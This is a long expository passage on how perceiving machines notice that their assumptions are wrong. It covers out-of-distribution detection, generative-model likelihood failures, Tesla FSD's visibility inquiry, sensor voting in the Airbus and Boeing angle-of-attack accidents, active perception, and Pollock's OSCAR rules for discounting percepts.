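A robot can make the same comparison with whole images. *Imagination-enabled Robot Perception* (Mania, Kenfack and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for robots that handle objects in homes and shops. When the software detects an object, it places a stored three-dimensional model of it in a virtual copy of the room, which runs on the game engine Unreal Engine 4. It also copies the robot's position and joint angles into the virtual room. A virtual camera then produces the colour and depth images that the real camera should be receiving.

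The system compares the two sets of images in each region that contains a detected object. If they differ too much, it treats its estimate of the object's position or type as wrong, refines it, and repeats the comparison. It also tests the estimated position in a physics simulation. If a virtual plate overlaps another object or falls when the simulation starts, the estimated position was probably wrong.

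This test gives more information than a single innovation, because it can show where in the image the disagreement lies. A robot that expects a lid on a milk carton can check the region where the lid should be. But Mania and colleagues designed the robot to respond to a mismatch by changing its beliefs about the objects. The expected image also depends on the map of the room, the robot's position and the stored models, which the basic loop takes as given. If someone had moved the table, the software might try several wrong positions for the plate before anything led it to check the map.

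The method also requires models of almost everything the robot will meet, and rendered images realistic enough for simple comparisons. A new lamp could change many pixels without making any belief about the plate false. This makes it hard to choose a threshold at which the robot ignores harmless changes in appearance but still notices a missing lid.

### Scores for unfamiliar images

A network trained to label photographs has no expected image to compare with the real one. Out-of-distribution detection methods are designed to recognise inputs unlike the training data without this comparison. They compute a score for each image and flag the image if its score crosses a threshold, which researchers often set so that 95% of images similar to the training data pass.

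Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the network's own confidence as the score. The last layer of such a network produces a number z for each class, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z for class k) / Σ exp(z for each class)

The score is the largest of the softmax probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that it tended to be lower for foreign inputs than for familiar ones, which makes it a useful baseline. But softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers the network gives to the labels, so the score can be high even when all the numbers are low. For example, if a network is choosing between "cat" and "dog", the probability of "cat" is 99.8% whether it gives them 8 and 2 or 1 and −5.

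*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) keeps this information by using the logarithm of the sum in the denominator as the score. The score is about 8 in the first case and about 1 in the second. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) instead measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average features of each training class, scaled by how much those features normally vary. This is the NIS formula for several quantities, with a class average in place of the predicted reading.

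All three scores use a network that learned to tell its training classes apart. Li and colleagues (2025) argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a network cannot be expected to recognise when an input belongs to none of those classes. A network that separates cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs, and it may be uncertain about an ordinary photograph of an unusual dog. Li and colleagues found that larger networks, more training data and combinations of scores did not remove this problem.

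These scores do measure something other than unfamiliarity, but they can still be useful if they separate familiar from foreign images in the cases that matter in practice. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang et al., 2023) compared many methods using networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It reported the chance that a random foreign image gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than chance. ASH, one of the best methods, reached about 96% when the foreign images were very different from the training classes, but only about 78% when they showed new classes that resembled the training classes. The simple confidence score reached 76% on those similar classes, so most of the gain from the newer method was on the easier images.

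Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss some false assumptions, because a dent lit from below by a floor lamp looks exactly like a familiar bump lit from above.

### Why foreign images can be more probable

An apparent way around the problem with classifiers is to train a model of the images themselves and flag any image to which it assigns a low probability. Bishop (1994) proposed a version of this in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. By the late 2010s, generative models could assign a probability to a full colour image, so researchers could try the idea on photographs.

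In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained a generative model called Glow on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model assigned the house numbers a higher probability than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The house numbers scored about 2.4 bits per pixel value and the new photographs about 3.5, where fewer bits mean a more probable image. The same error occurred with other kinds of generative model and with models trained on other collections.

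This happens mostly because the pictures are plain. House-number images have smooth backgrounds and less variation, and their pixel values fall near the middle of the range the model learned. Serrà and colleagues (2020), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, found that images to which these models assigned high probability tended to be ones that ordinary software could compress into small files.

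An image can be too probable under a model to have plausibly come from it. Suppose the model treats an image as 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable image is the one in which every number is zero. But the sum of the squares of 1,000 such numbers is nearly always between about 900 and 1,100, so the model would practically never generate an image close to all zeros. Now take a foreign image whose numbers have half the standard deviation. Its sum of squares is about 250, and its probability density is typically exp(375) times that of a familiar image, so a test that rejects only improbable images would accept it.

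A test that also flags probabilities that are too high would catch this image, just as a very small NIS can show that a tracker overestimates its uncertainty. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed such a test later in 2019. The test fails when a foreign image has the same probability as a typical familiar one. Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead divided the image's probability by the probability from a second model trained to capture mainly background. Serrà and colleagues corrected the image's probability for the size of its compressed file. Both methods reduce the advantage of plain images, and worked much better than raw probability on the image collections that had exposed the problem.

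Better generative models alone would not solve this problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2021) showed in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that an input's density depends on how engineers encode it. Recording brightness on a logarithmic scale instead of a linear one can change how the same pictures rank by density, even though it neither adds nor removes information. Low density alone therefore cannot define which inputs are foreign.

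### What can be proved

Fang and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any learning method could be guaranteed to work. In their setting, the learner is trained only on familiar examples. It succeeds only if it approaches the best detector in its hypothesis space as the number of examples grows, whatever the foreign inputs are.

"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that, in several general settings, learning from familiar inputs alone cannot guarantee a nearly optimal rule for detecting foreign ones. One such setting is when familiar and foreign inputs can overlap. For example, suppose familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and foreign readings follow the same curve centred on either +3 or −3. The best rule is to flag everything above 1.5 in the first case and everything below −1.5 in the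 second, and either rule wrongly flags 6.7% of familiar readings. A learner that doesn't know which case it is in could flag both ends, but it would then wrongly flag 13.4% of familiar readings, twice as many as necessary. Additional familiar readings would not help it choose, because they contain no information about where the foreign ones are centred.

Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, for instance when familiar and foreign inputs never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the learner's hypothesis space is rich enough. This guarantee has little practical value for cameras because the number of possible images, though finite, is 256^3,072 even for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

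The impossibility results rule out a guarantee that a detector will work on every foreign distribution, but engineers building a detector for a car don't need that guarantee. They know that fog, low sun, dust and dirt on the lens are the likely problems, and they can collect examples of each. A detector trained on those examples can work well without any general ability to recognise the unfamiliar. The remaining risks are that the list is incomplete or that the detector reacts too late.

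### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has to solve this problem on public roads. It is a driver-supervised assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" when it began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021. This software is meant to detect when the cameras' view is no longer good enough and warn the driver.

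NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024 after four reports of crashes in reduced visibility. In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Under Investigation by NHTSA*. On 18 March 2026, with the count at nine incidents, one of them fatal, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering about 3.2 million vehicles. This is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or presses for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

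In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. The agency also learned of more crashes in similar surroundings from Tesla's answers. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

It is hard to judge a camera from its own images. If the software is tracking a car and the car suddenly vanishes, the image disagrees with the prediction, and a program can test that disagreement. But if the software never detected the car, it predicted an empty road, and a washed-out image is consistent with that prediction, so there is no disagreement to test.

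Fog makes this worse because contrast falls exponentially with distance. If visibility is 100 metres, meaning that 5% of the contrast remains at that distance, a car 50 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast and a car 150 metres away keeps about 1%. The nearby road can look normal while everything farther away fades to an even grey. At 65 mph, a car covers 100 metres in about three and a half seconds. Fog also makes pictures smoother, and the generative models described above tended to assign higher probabilities to smooth pictures. Tesla has not published how its detector works, so it may well avoid mistaking fog's smoothness for a sign that the picture is normal.

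Glare should be easier to recognise because it drives many pixels to their maximum value, but a white truck in sunshine can have the same effect. The software also has to determine whether the overexposed area could be hiding something important. Information from outside the image would help. The time, the camera's position and its compass heading are enough to calculate where the sun is, and a map can show which signs the camera should be able to see.

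Radar could provide an independent check of this kind, because fog and glare affect it far less. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued against ordinary radar in messages published by Electrek, which is openly critical of the company. He said that it added more noise than information and that cameras alone would be safer. He conceded that cameras with a high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. His argument is about how accurately the car can locate things when it combines the two sensors, so it doesn't settle whether radar is worth having as an alarm. Even a crude radar can signal an obstacle where the cameras show empty road, though some of these alarms would be false.

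Tesla began work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Engineers developed the update with at least one of these crashes in mind, but by Tesla's own analysis it might have affected only three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it, and not necessarily by preventing them. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Almost a year later, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed this technique or which vehicles had it.

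Like the robotaxi crashes, these nine incidents cannot show how often the software fails. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, so the count may be incomplete.

In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asked for better evidence, which anyone would need to judge such a system. It requested the detector's thresholds, its counts of correct and false alarms, and the number of training examples that showed fog, glare or dust. It also asked how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view after the problem first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise.

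An alert is useful only if the driver notices it. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the changes affected drivers. It also asked whether certain public statements were accurate, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Another request concerned an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considered relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras. The document's contents are not public, but Electrek inferred from the title that it probably shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss.

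On 6 August, NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The answers about how the detector works and how often it errs were still due on 12 August. The chronology in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to mid-October but lists no step in the inquiry after the March upgrade. Outsiders may not learn much from Tesla's answers, because the company claimed confidentiality for the whole of an earlier reply, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version of that reply exists.

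## Deciding whether the sensor, the model or the world has changed

A large innovation shows that something the system relied on is false, but it doesn't identify what. Suppose a tracker has followed a parked car for some time and places it at 0 metres. The next reading, a second later, is 5 metres. The innovation would be the same whether the car had driven off, the sensor had picked up a false echo from a road sign, or someone had knocked the sensor so that every reading was now 5 metres too high.

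The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem for laboratory experiments in 1906. A prediction follows from many premises together, so when it fails, we can deduce only that at least one premise is false.

A system can do better if it has a probability for each kind of fault. The table below gives an invented example in which false echoes fall anywhere within a 100-metre range, cars set off at any speed up to 10 metres per second, and a knock can shift the sensor by up to 10 metres either way. Ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre.

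| Explanation | Probability before the reading | Probability after a reading of 5 m | Next reading to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False echo | 1% | 48% | About 0 m |
| Car has driven off | 0.1% | 48% | About 10 m |
| Sensor has shifted | 0.01% | 2% | About 5 m |
| Ordinary noise | 98.89% | 1% | About 0 m |

A false echo is ten times as common as a departing car, but a departing car is ten times as likely to produce a reading near 5 metres, so the two explanations are equally likely. If the next reading is 10 metres, the probability that the car has driven off rises above 99%. If the next reading is 5 metres again, a shifted sensor and a slower car are about equally likely, and the system needs a third reading.

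Waiting doesn't always help. A car that rolled forward 5 metres and stopped would produce the same readings as a shifted sensor, however long the tracker watched it. The tracker would have to measure something else, such as a wall whose position it knows, because a shifted sensor would misplace the wall too.

### Filters that discard surprising readings

Many filters discard any reading whose innovation exceeds a threshold, which amounts to assuming in advance that every very surprising reading is a false echo. Engineers call this outlier rejection, or gating. They use it because a single false echo 500 metres off would shift an average of 100 readings by 5 metres. A filter that discards readings more than three predicted standard deviations from its prediction avoids this, and if its model is correct, it loses only about three good readings in a thousand.

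If the model is false, the same rule discards the evidence against it. The earlier tracker assumes its target is stationary while the target drifts at 0.1 metres per second. With this rule added, the tracker begins to discard a noticeable share of its readings after about 40 seconds, and discards nearly all of them after 75 seconds. Its estimate stops at about 2.6 metres, with a reported error of about 0.14 metres. After 400 seconds the target is at 40 metres, so the tracker is about 37 metres off. Without outlier rejection it would have been 20 metres off, because the later readings would have moved the estimate in the right direction.

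The program could detect this by counting the readings it rejects. If the model were true and the sensor were working, three readings in a row would fall outside the threshold only about twice in 100 million attempts. The count doesn't show whether the sensor is faulty or the model is false, but the pattern of the rejected readings often does, so the program has to store them. Readings that lie along a straight line suggest a moving object, while an identical value repeated without the usual noise suggests a stuck sensor. A filter that responded by raising its estimate of the sensor's noise would start accepting the readings again, but if the target were moving, the filter would be attributing that movement to the sensor.

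### How voting works

A second sensor of the same kind helps detect a fault, but not locate it. In *737 AoA and Redundancy* (satcom.guru, 2019), former Boeing engineer Peter Lemme explains the usual design choices. If two sensors disagree, the system can switch off the function that depends on them, which prevents it from acting on bad data. If the function has to keep working, engineers add a third sensor and use the majority reading.

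The aircraft cases below concern the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If it grows too large, the wings stall, meaning they lose much of their lift. A small vane on the fuselage measures the angle by turning with the airflow. Airbus A320-family jets have three of these vanes, and the *Interim Report* (2015) from Germany's air accident agency, the BFU, describes how the flight control computers compare them. The computers average the three angles and reject any vane whose reading differs from the average by more than a threshold. If vanes 1 and 2 both pass, the computers use only those two in later calculations.

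Suppose the true angle is 1.5 degrees and vane 1 is stuck at 4.5. The average is 2.5 degrees, so vane 1 is 2 degrees away from it and the two working vanes are each 1 degree away. With a threshold of 1.5 degrees, the computers would correctly reject vane 1. If vanes 1 and 2 are both stuck at 4.5 degrees, the average is 3.5. The stuck vanes are then each 1 degree away and the working vane is 2 degrees away, so the computers reject the working vane. Whenever two of three readings match, the third is twice as far from the average as each of the others, whether it is right or wrong.

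Voting therefore depends on sensors failing independently. If each of three vanes fails independently on one flight in 1,000, two or more fail together on about three flights in a million. If a shared cause, such as water, also disables two vanes at once on one flight in 10,000, double failures become more than 30 times as common, and nearly all of them come from the shared cause. With five vanes, three independent failures would coincide only about once in 100 million flights, but the extra vanes would help much less against water that reached most of them.

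A shared cause can also make the faulty sensors agree. Two vanes that break for unrelated reasons will probably give different wrong values, so comparing them can reveal the fault. In cruise, however, the angle of attack hardly changes, so two vanes that freeze within a few minutes of each other stick at almost the same angle. The voting system then classifies both as working because their readings agree.

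### XL Airways Germany 888T, 2008

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011) describe the investigation by their agency, the BEA, which handles air accidents in France. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze while the aircraft was cruising.

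Albright (2016), who quotes the BEA's final report at length, says the two vanes stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The monitoring system did not warn the crew, because the vanes had stuck at almost the same time and angle.

The crew was flying a series of checks before returning the leased aircraft to its owner. In one check, pilots slow the aircraft until the automatic protection against stalling takes over. The protection never activated, because the computers were using the frozen angles, which still corresponded to normal cruise.

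The frozen vanes also made the pilots' display wrong. The computers use the measured angle and the current airspeed to calculate the speeds at which the protection should act. With the measured angle fixed, these displayed limits became proportional to the airspeed. For example, a limit at 70% of the airspeed would be 140 knots when the aircraft was flying at 200 knots and 84 knots when it was flying at 120, so the aircraft could never slow down enough to reach it.

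The third vane was still working, and at 99 knots it set off the stall warning at close to the correct angle. If this aircraft's computers followed the rule the BFU later described, they based the protection on vanes 1 and 2 whether or not they had formally rejected vane 3. Vane 3's correct signal could then trigger the stall warning but not the protection the crew was waiting for.

A better check detected the problem. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. In level flight the wings' lift equals the weight, and at a fixed angle lift is proportional to the square of the airspeed. If a vane sticks and the aircraft slows from 250 to 200 knots, the weight calculated from the angle falls by 36%, although the aircraft has burned very little fuel. Ice in the vanes could not affect the fuel calculation.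 The difference between the two weights produced a "CHECK GW" (gross weight) message on a cockpit display. According to the BEA findings that Albright quotes, the crew did not notice it.

After the stall warning, the system made the opposite mistake by classing the effects of real motion as an equipment fault. The captain applied full thrust, and the aircraft began to roll and pitch violently. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, this made the airspeed measurements diverge, and the flight control system treated the divergence as a failure of all three air data computers. It switched to a simpler mode without automatic trim, which left the horizontal stabiliser, the small rear wing that balances the aircraft, in the full nose-up position. The system displayed a message to trim by hand, but nobody did. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first stall warning.

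### A similar fault over Spain, 2014

On 5 November 2014, two vanes froze on an Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. This time the protection acted when it should not have. It activates at a lower angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 accelerated, this limit dropped to 4.2 degrees, below the 4.5 degrees that the computers had calculated from the frozen vanes. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander stopped the descent by pulling his control stick fully back, and had to keep pulling to stay level.

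The computers rejected unit 3, the working vane's unit, about a minute after the descent began, so the vote did not start it. The computers had been using only units 1 and 2 even while unit 3 was officially still valid.

The rejection misled the people trying to find the fault. An automatic failure message listed sensor 3, and the airline's technicians suggested that the crew could, if necessary, switch off its unit. The crew did so, nothing changed, and they switched it back on. The technicians then looked at the measured angles and suggested that vanes 1 and 2 had frozen. Fifty-five minutes after the trouble began, the crew switched off unit 2, which disabled the protection, and the aircraft flew normally. It landed safely. The manufacturer later examined the vanes in the BFU's presence and found no damage or contamination that would explain why they had stuck.

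Airbus and the European regulator responded with an emergency procedure for crews to switch off two of the three units, and the regulator later required airlines to replace the types of vane most prone to blocking. Bureau Veritas had already ordered inspections or modifications of A320s in *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991), because two vanes reading high together could make the aircraft pitch down. Engineers had known for over 20 years that vane failures might not be independent, but the voting rule still treated two matching vanes as reliable.

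### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX had a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when it calculated that the angle of attack was too high. According to the *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, the only sensor supplying MCAS with data was faulty.

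The aircraft had a vane on each side, and the good vane's reading could have contradicted the faulty one's. But MCAS did not compare the two readings, so it could not detect a disagreement, and there was no vote in which faulty sensors could overrule a good one.

The 737 uses the angle of attack to correct its airspeed and altitude measurements, so a false angle on the captain's side also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differ from the co-pilot's. A single faulty vane can therefore produce a stall warning together with alerts that the airspeeds and altitudes disagree, according to satcom.guru. While MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, the pilots had to work out that one sensor had caused all these warnings.

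Boeing's safety case relied on the crew as the fallback. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Maintenance staff also had a chance to find the fault. The aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, after the airline installed the vane, but that crew's written report was incomplete and nobody corrected the fault.

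In March 2019, the same sequence began on another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed. Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In* reports that the plane's left vane failed just after take-off and that the BEA considered a bird strike the most likely cause.

Lemme argues that each aircraft could have identified its faulty vane without checking the other vane. During the take-off run, the wheels hold the aircraft at a known angle to the ground and the air comes from almost straight ahead, so a vane with a large constant error gives a plainly wrong reading. He concludes that the Lion Air computers should have marked the vane as failed before the aircraft left the ground. On the Ethiopian flight, the reading changed faster than the aircraft's angle plausibly could, so a test of its rate of change should have caught the fault within seconds.

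Boeing's proposed redesign compared both vanes and disabled MCAS if they disagreed. This would protect against a fault in one vane, like Lion Air's or Ethiopian's. The comparison would not have detected the fault near Perpignan, where the two frozen vanes agreed to within half a degree. A check on the runway would also have missed it, because the vanes froze only in cruise. Different checks rely on different assumptions, so an aircraft that combines several is less likely to miss a fault than one with extra copies of the same sensor.

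### Testing an explanation by acting

An agent that can move can test whether the sensor, the model or the world has changed by taking an action for which these explanations predict different results, instead of waiting for a reading that separates them. This is one use of active perception. *Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) defines an active perceiver as an agent that knows why it wants to sense something, then chooses what to perceive and how, when and where to do so. A security camera that sweeps from side to side on a timer does not qualify, because what it sees does not affect where it looks next.

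A single touch can add a lot to what the bump-and-dent system learns by looking. In the room with the floor lamp, the system stayed 95% sure that each dent was a bump, however many patches it saw. Suppose it gets a robotic finger that correctly distinguishes bumps from dents 98% of the time. If the finger reports a dent, the odds of a bump fall from 19 to 1 to about 0.4 to 1, which makes the probability of a dent 72%. A second touch with the same result raises it to 99%. The result is also evidence against the assumption that the light comes from above, so it affects the system's estimates for patches it has not touched.

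The second touch provides full additional evidence only if its errors are independent of those of the first. A bent finger would produce the same error twice, just as the frozen vanes did. Changing the viewpoint reduces this problem when the error comes from something like a reflection, which looks different from another angle. Bajcsy and colleagues describe a knife detector that is right 90% of the time, which is good enough for searching a picture collection. But a kitchen robot that relied on it would pick up the wrong object one time in ten, so they suggest using the detector only to show the robot where to look more closely.

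In 1971, the computer scientists Harry Barrow and Robin Popplestone proposed that a machine could resolve an ambiguous view by moving round an object or prodding it. A year earlier, Martin Tenenbaum, who worked with the team that built the mobile robot Shakey at the Stanford Research Institute, had described a vision system that adjusted its own camera. He demonstrated it on five tasks, including measuring distance, recognising colours and checking whether an expected edge was there. He reported that matching the camera's settings to each task made perception more reliable and efficient. The summary that Bajcsy and colleagues quote gives no error rates, so it supports the principle but doesn't show how large the benefit was.

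Rafiee and Sutton (2026) argue in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* that a system trained only to predict video might learn the order in which traffic lights change, but would have nothing else to rely on when a light broke. A system that had learned by acting, they say, could try to find out what was wrong, or press the button for a crossing signal. But the ability to act is not enough. If the system's hypothesis space did not include broken lights, it would have no reason to press the button.

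Aircraft crews can run such tests too. If a pilot gently raises the nose, a vane will turn unless it is frozen. Over Spain, the nose-down command continued after the crew switched off unit 3, which suggested that unit 3 was not causing it. Switching off unit 2 stopped the command, but this did not by itself prove that vane 2 had frozen, because the computers had already rejected unit 3 and losing another unit disabled the protection whether or not vane 2 was frozen. The constant angles from the first two vanes while the aircraft manoeuvred were better evidence.

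Tests can also be dangerous. The aircraft near Perpignan stalled while its crew was slowing down to test whether the protection worked. Airbus's manual requires crews to do this check at about 14,000 feet, plan for a malfunction and decide beforehand how to stop. This crew began at about 4,000 feet without stating the minimum speeds, and kept slowing down because the protection had not responded. If they had agreed on a minimum speed and stopped there, the same manoeuvre would probably have revealed the broken protection while they still had control of the aircraft.

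## Explicit rules for doubting what the sensors report

Once the airline's technicians suspected that two vanes had frozen on the A321 over Spain, they had a reason to distrust anything calculated from those vanes' readings. John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, wrote general rules for this kind of reasoning and implemented them in a program called OSCAR.

### A percept as a reason

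In Pollock's *Perceiving and Reasoning About a Changing World*, a percept, such as a mug's looking red, is the last stage of sensory processing before the agent believes anything. If a designer made each percept produce a belief automatically and let reasoning start from there, the agent would not have inferred the belief from anything. Pollock argues that it therefore could not correct the belief rationally.

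Suppose a robot sees a mug that looks red, and its software stores only "the mug is red". The robot later learns that the lamp in the room is red. This is evidence that looking red is a poor guide to being red under that lamp, not that the mug is some other colour. But the robot has no record that its belief depended on how the mug looked.

Pollock's argument allows some kinds of correction. If someone told the robot that the mug was white, it could still replace the stored belief, because it would have what Pollock calls a rebutting defeater, a reason to deny the conclusion. The red lamp is an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the percept supports the conclusion. An agent can use an undercutting defeater only if it has kept track of the link between the percept and the conclusion.

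The robot could instead automatically form beliefs about its own input, such as "the mug looks red to me", and infer the colour from those. Pollock accepts that this would work, but considers the extra layer of beliefs a waste of computation. OSCAR infers beliefs about the world directly from percepts and stores each inference. Its first rule is:

**PERCEPTION.** If the agent has a percept with content P at time t, it has a defeasible reason to believe that P is true at t.

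A "defeasible" reason is good enough to act on, but later information can defeat it. The time matters because the world changes. In one of Pollock's test runs, an object called Fred looks red at time 1 and blue at time 30. Because the percepts have times, OSCAR can believe that Fred was red and later blue; otherwise they would support contradictory beliefs and cancel each other out.

To judge Fred's colour at time 50, OSCAR also assumes that things tend to stay as they were, with confidence that falls over time. By then, support for "red" has fallen to 0.904, while support for the more recent "blue" is still 0.960, so OSCAR concludes that Fred is blue.

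Pollock argues that no agent could learn from scratch that objects' properties tend to last. To find out whether colours last, it would have to look at the same object twice. But it recognises an object partly by its colour, shape and other visible properties, so it would already be assuming that most of these last. Designers therefore have to build in a general presumption of stability, which the agent can refine by learning that some properties change faster than others.

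### Discounting a percept

Every reason in OSCAR has a strength between 0 and 1. A strength of r corresponds to the probability

p = 0.5 × (r + 1)

so a strength of 0 is no better than a coin toss and a strength of 1 is certainty. If PERCEPTION has a strength of 0.9, the agent treats its percepts as 95% reliable. Pollock intends this figure to match roughly how reliable the agent's senses are in the conditions where it normally works. Another rule covers other conditions:

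**PERCEPTUAL-RELIABILITY.** Suppose the agent believes that circumstance R holds at time t, and that in R a percept with content P has a probability of at most s of being right. If s is below 0.5 × (r + 1), the agent may not use PERCEPTION at its full strength.

Suppose the robot learns that the light is tinted and that under such light things that look red are red only 70% of the time. Because 70% is less than 95%, the rule defeats the original inference. The percept is still some evidence, however, and OSCAR has a rule for using what is left of it:

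Under **DISCOUNTED-PERCEPTION**, if s is above 0.5 but below 0.5 × (r + 1), the percept is a defeasible reason of strength 2 × (s − 0.5).

This is the earlier formula solved for r. For the tinted light it gives 2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4, so the strength falls from 0.9 to 0.4. At 50% or below, the discounted percept provides no support. If the agent knows of several conditions that each make its percepts less reliable, a further rule, PERCEPTUAL-UNRELIABILITY, leaves only the weakest inference.

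Pollock tested these rules together in a run where PERCEPTION had a strength of 0.98. OSCAR received the percept first and information about the conditions afterwards.

| What OSCAR has just learned | Support for "Fred is red" | Corresponding probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fred looks red at time 10 | 0.98 | 99% |
| It was wearing red-tinted glasses at time 1, which make such percepts at most 80% reliable | 0.6 | 80% |
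| The light was red at time 1, which makes them at most 70% reliable | 0.4 | 70% |
| The light was no longer red at time 8 | 0.6 | 80% |

In this run, OSCAR needed support of at least 0.5 to answer the question. It therefore withdrew its answer when it learned about the red light, and restored it when it learned that the light had changed before the percept arrived. It did this without looking at Fred again, because it had stored what the belief depended on. Being able to withhold an answer also helps reliability, since a robot could use it to trigger a fallback.

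The run shows only that the rules work as Pollock intended. He used no camera, supplied the percept, the lighting conditions and the failure rates himself, and chose the 0.98 arbitrarily. He tested whether OSCAR reached the conclusion that seemed intuitively correct, so the result is no evidence of how accurate a real robot with these rules would be.

Using the lowest strength can also be wrong. Pollock notes that two conditions may partly cancel each other out, in which case the agent needs to know the reliability for the combination. They can also make each other worse, and then the lowest strength is too high. With ten possible conditions, there are 1,013 combinations of two or more, and nobody is likely to measure them all.

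Even when an undercutting defeater works, the agent may know less than it could. In the room with the floor lamp, every patch that looks like a bump is a dent. If OSCAR learned that the light came from below and that its "bump" percepts were always wrong there, PERCEPTUAL-RELIABILITY would make it drop the conclusion that a patch is a bump. To conclude that the patch is a dent, it would need to combine the percept with a separate belief that things that look like bumps in such light are dents.

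### Which circumstances count

PERCEPTUAL-RELIABILITY applies only if the circumstance R is "projectible", which roughly means that R is a suitable basis for generalising. To explain this restriction, Pollock points out that wearing rose-coloured glasses is a good reason to distrust how red things look, but having been born in the first second of the twentieth century is not.

Suppose one person in a billion was born in that second and one in a thousand is wearing rose-coloured glasses. Nearly everyone in the circumstance "born in that second or wearing rose-coloured glasses" is wearing the glasses, so for this group as a whole, looking red is a poor guide to being red. A person born in that second belongs to the group even without the glasses. If the rule accepted "or" circumstances, that person would have to distrust their colour vision because of when they were born.

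A system with probabilities for everything could avoid this by using all its information, including the fact that it isn't wearing the glasses. OSCAR uses separate rules with a few failure rates, and the lowest rate takes precedence, so it must restrict which circumstances can supply a rate. Pollock admits that there is no generally accepted theory of projectibility. His program accepts simple statements, their negations, and combinations joined by "and", a rule he calls simplistic.

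This stopgap depends on how engineers name things. If they used the single label "unusual conditions" for both fog and a rare software setting, OSCAR would accept it as a simple statement. A car with that setting could then distrust its cameras on a clear day because most "unusual conditions" are fog.

### Revising beliefs when they conflict

Ismail and Kasrin, in *High-Level Perception as Focused Belief Revision* (2010), use the extra layer of beliefs that Pollock considered unnecessary. Their agent first adds a belief about its own experience, such as "I now see the mug as red". Under normal circumstances, it then uses a set of assumptions about perception to infer that the mug is red. If this contradicts something it already believes, it has to give up a belief or an assumption.

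The agent stores, for each belief, the smallest sets of basic beliefs from which it follows. Suppose the agent believes four things: it sees the mug as red, things normally are the colour they look, the mug is white, and nothing white is red. Together these are contradictory. The agent removes whichever of the four it ranks lowest, along with any conclusion that no longer has support. It concludes that the mug is red if the belief that the mug is white ranks lowest, but gives up the assumption about colours if that ranks lowest. Ismail and Kasrin give the belief about the experience itself the highest rank.

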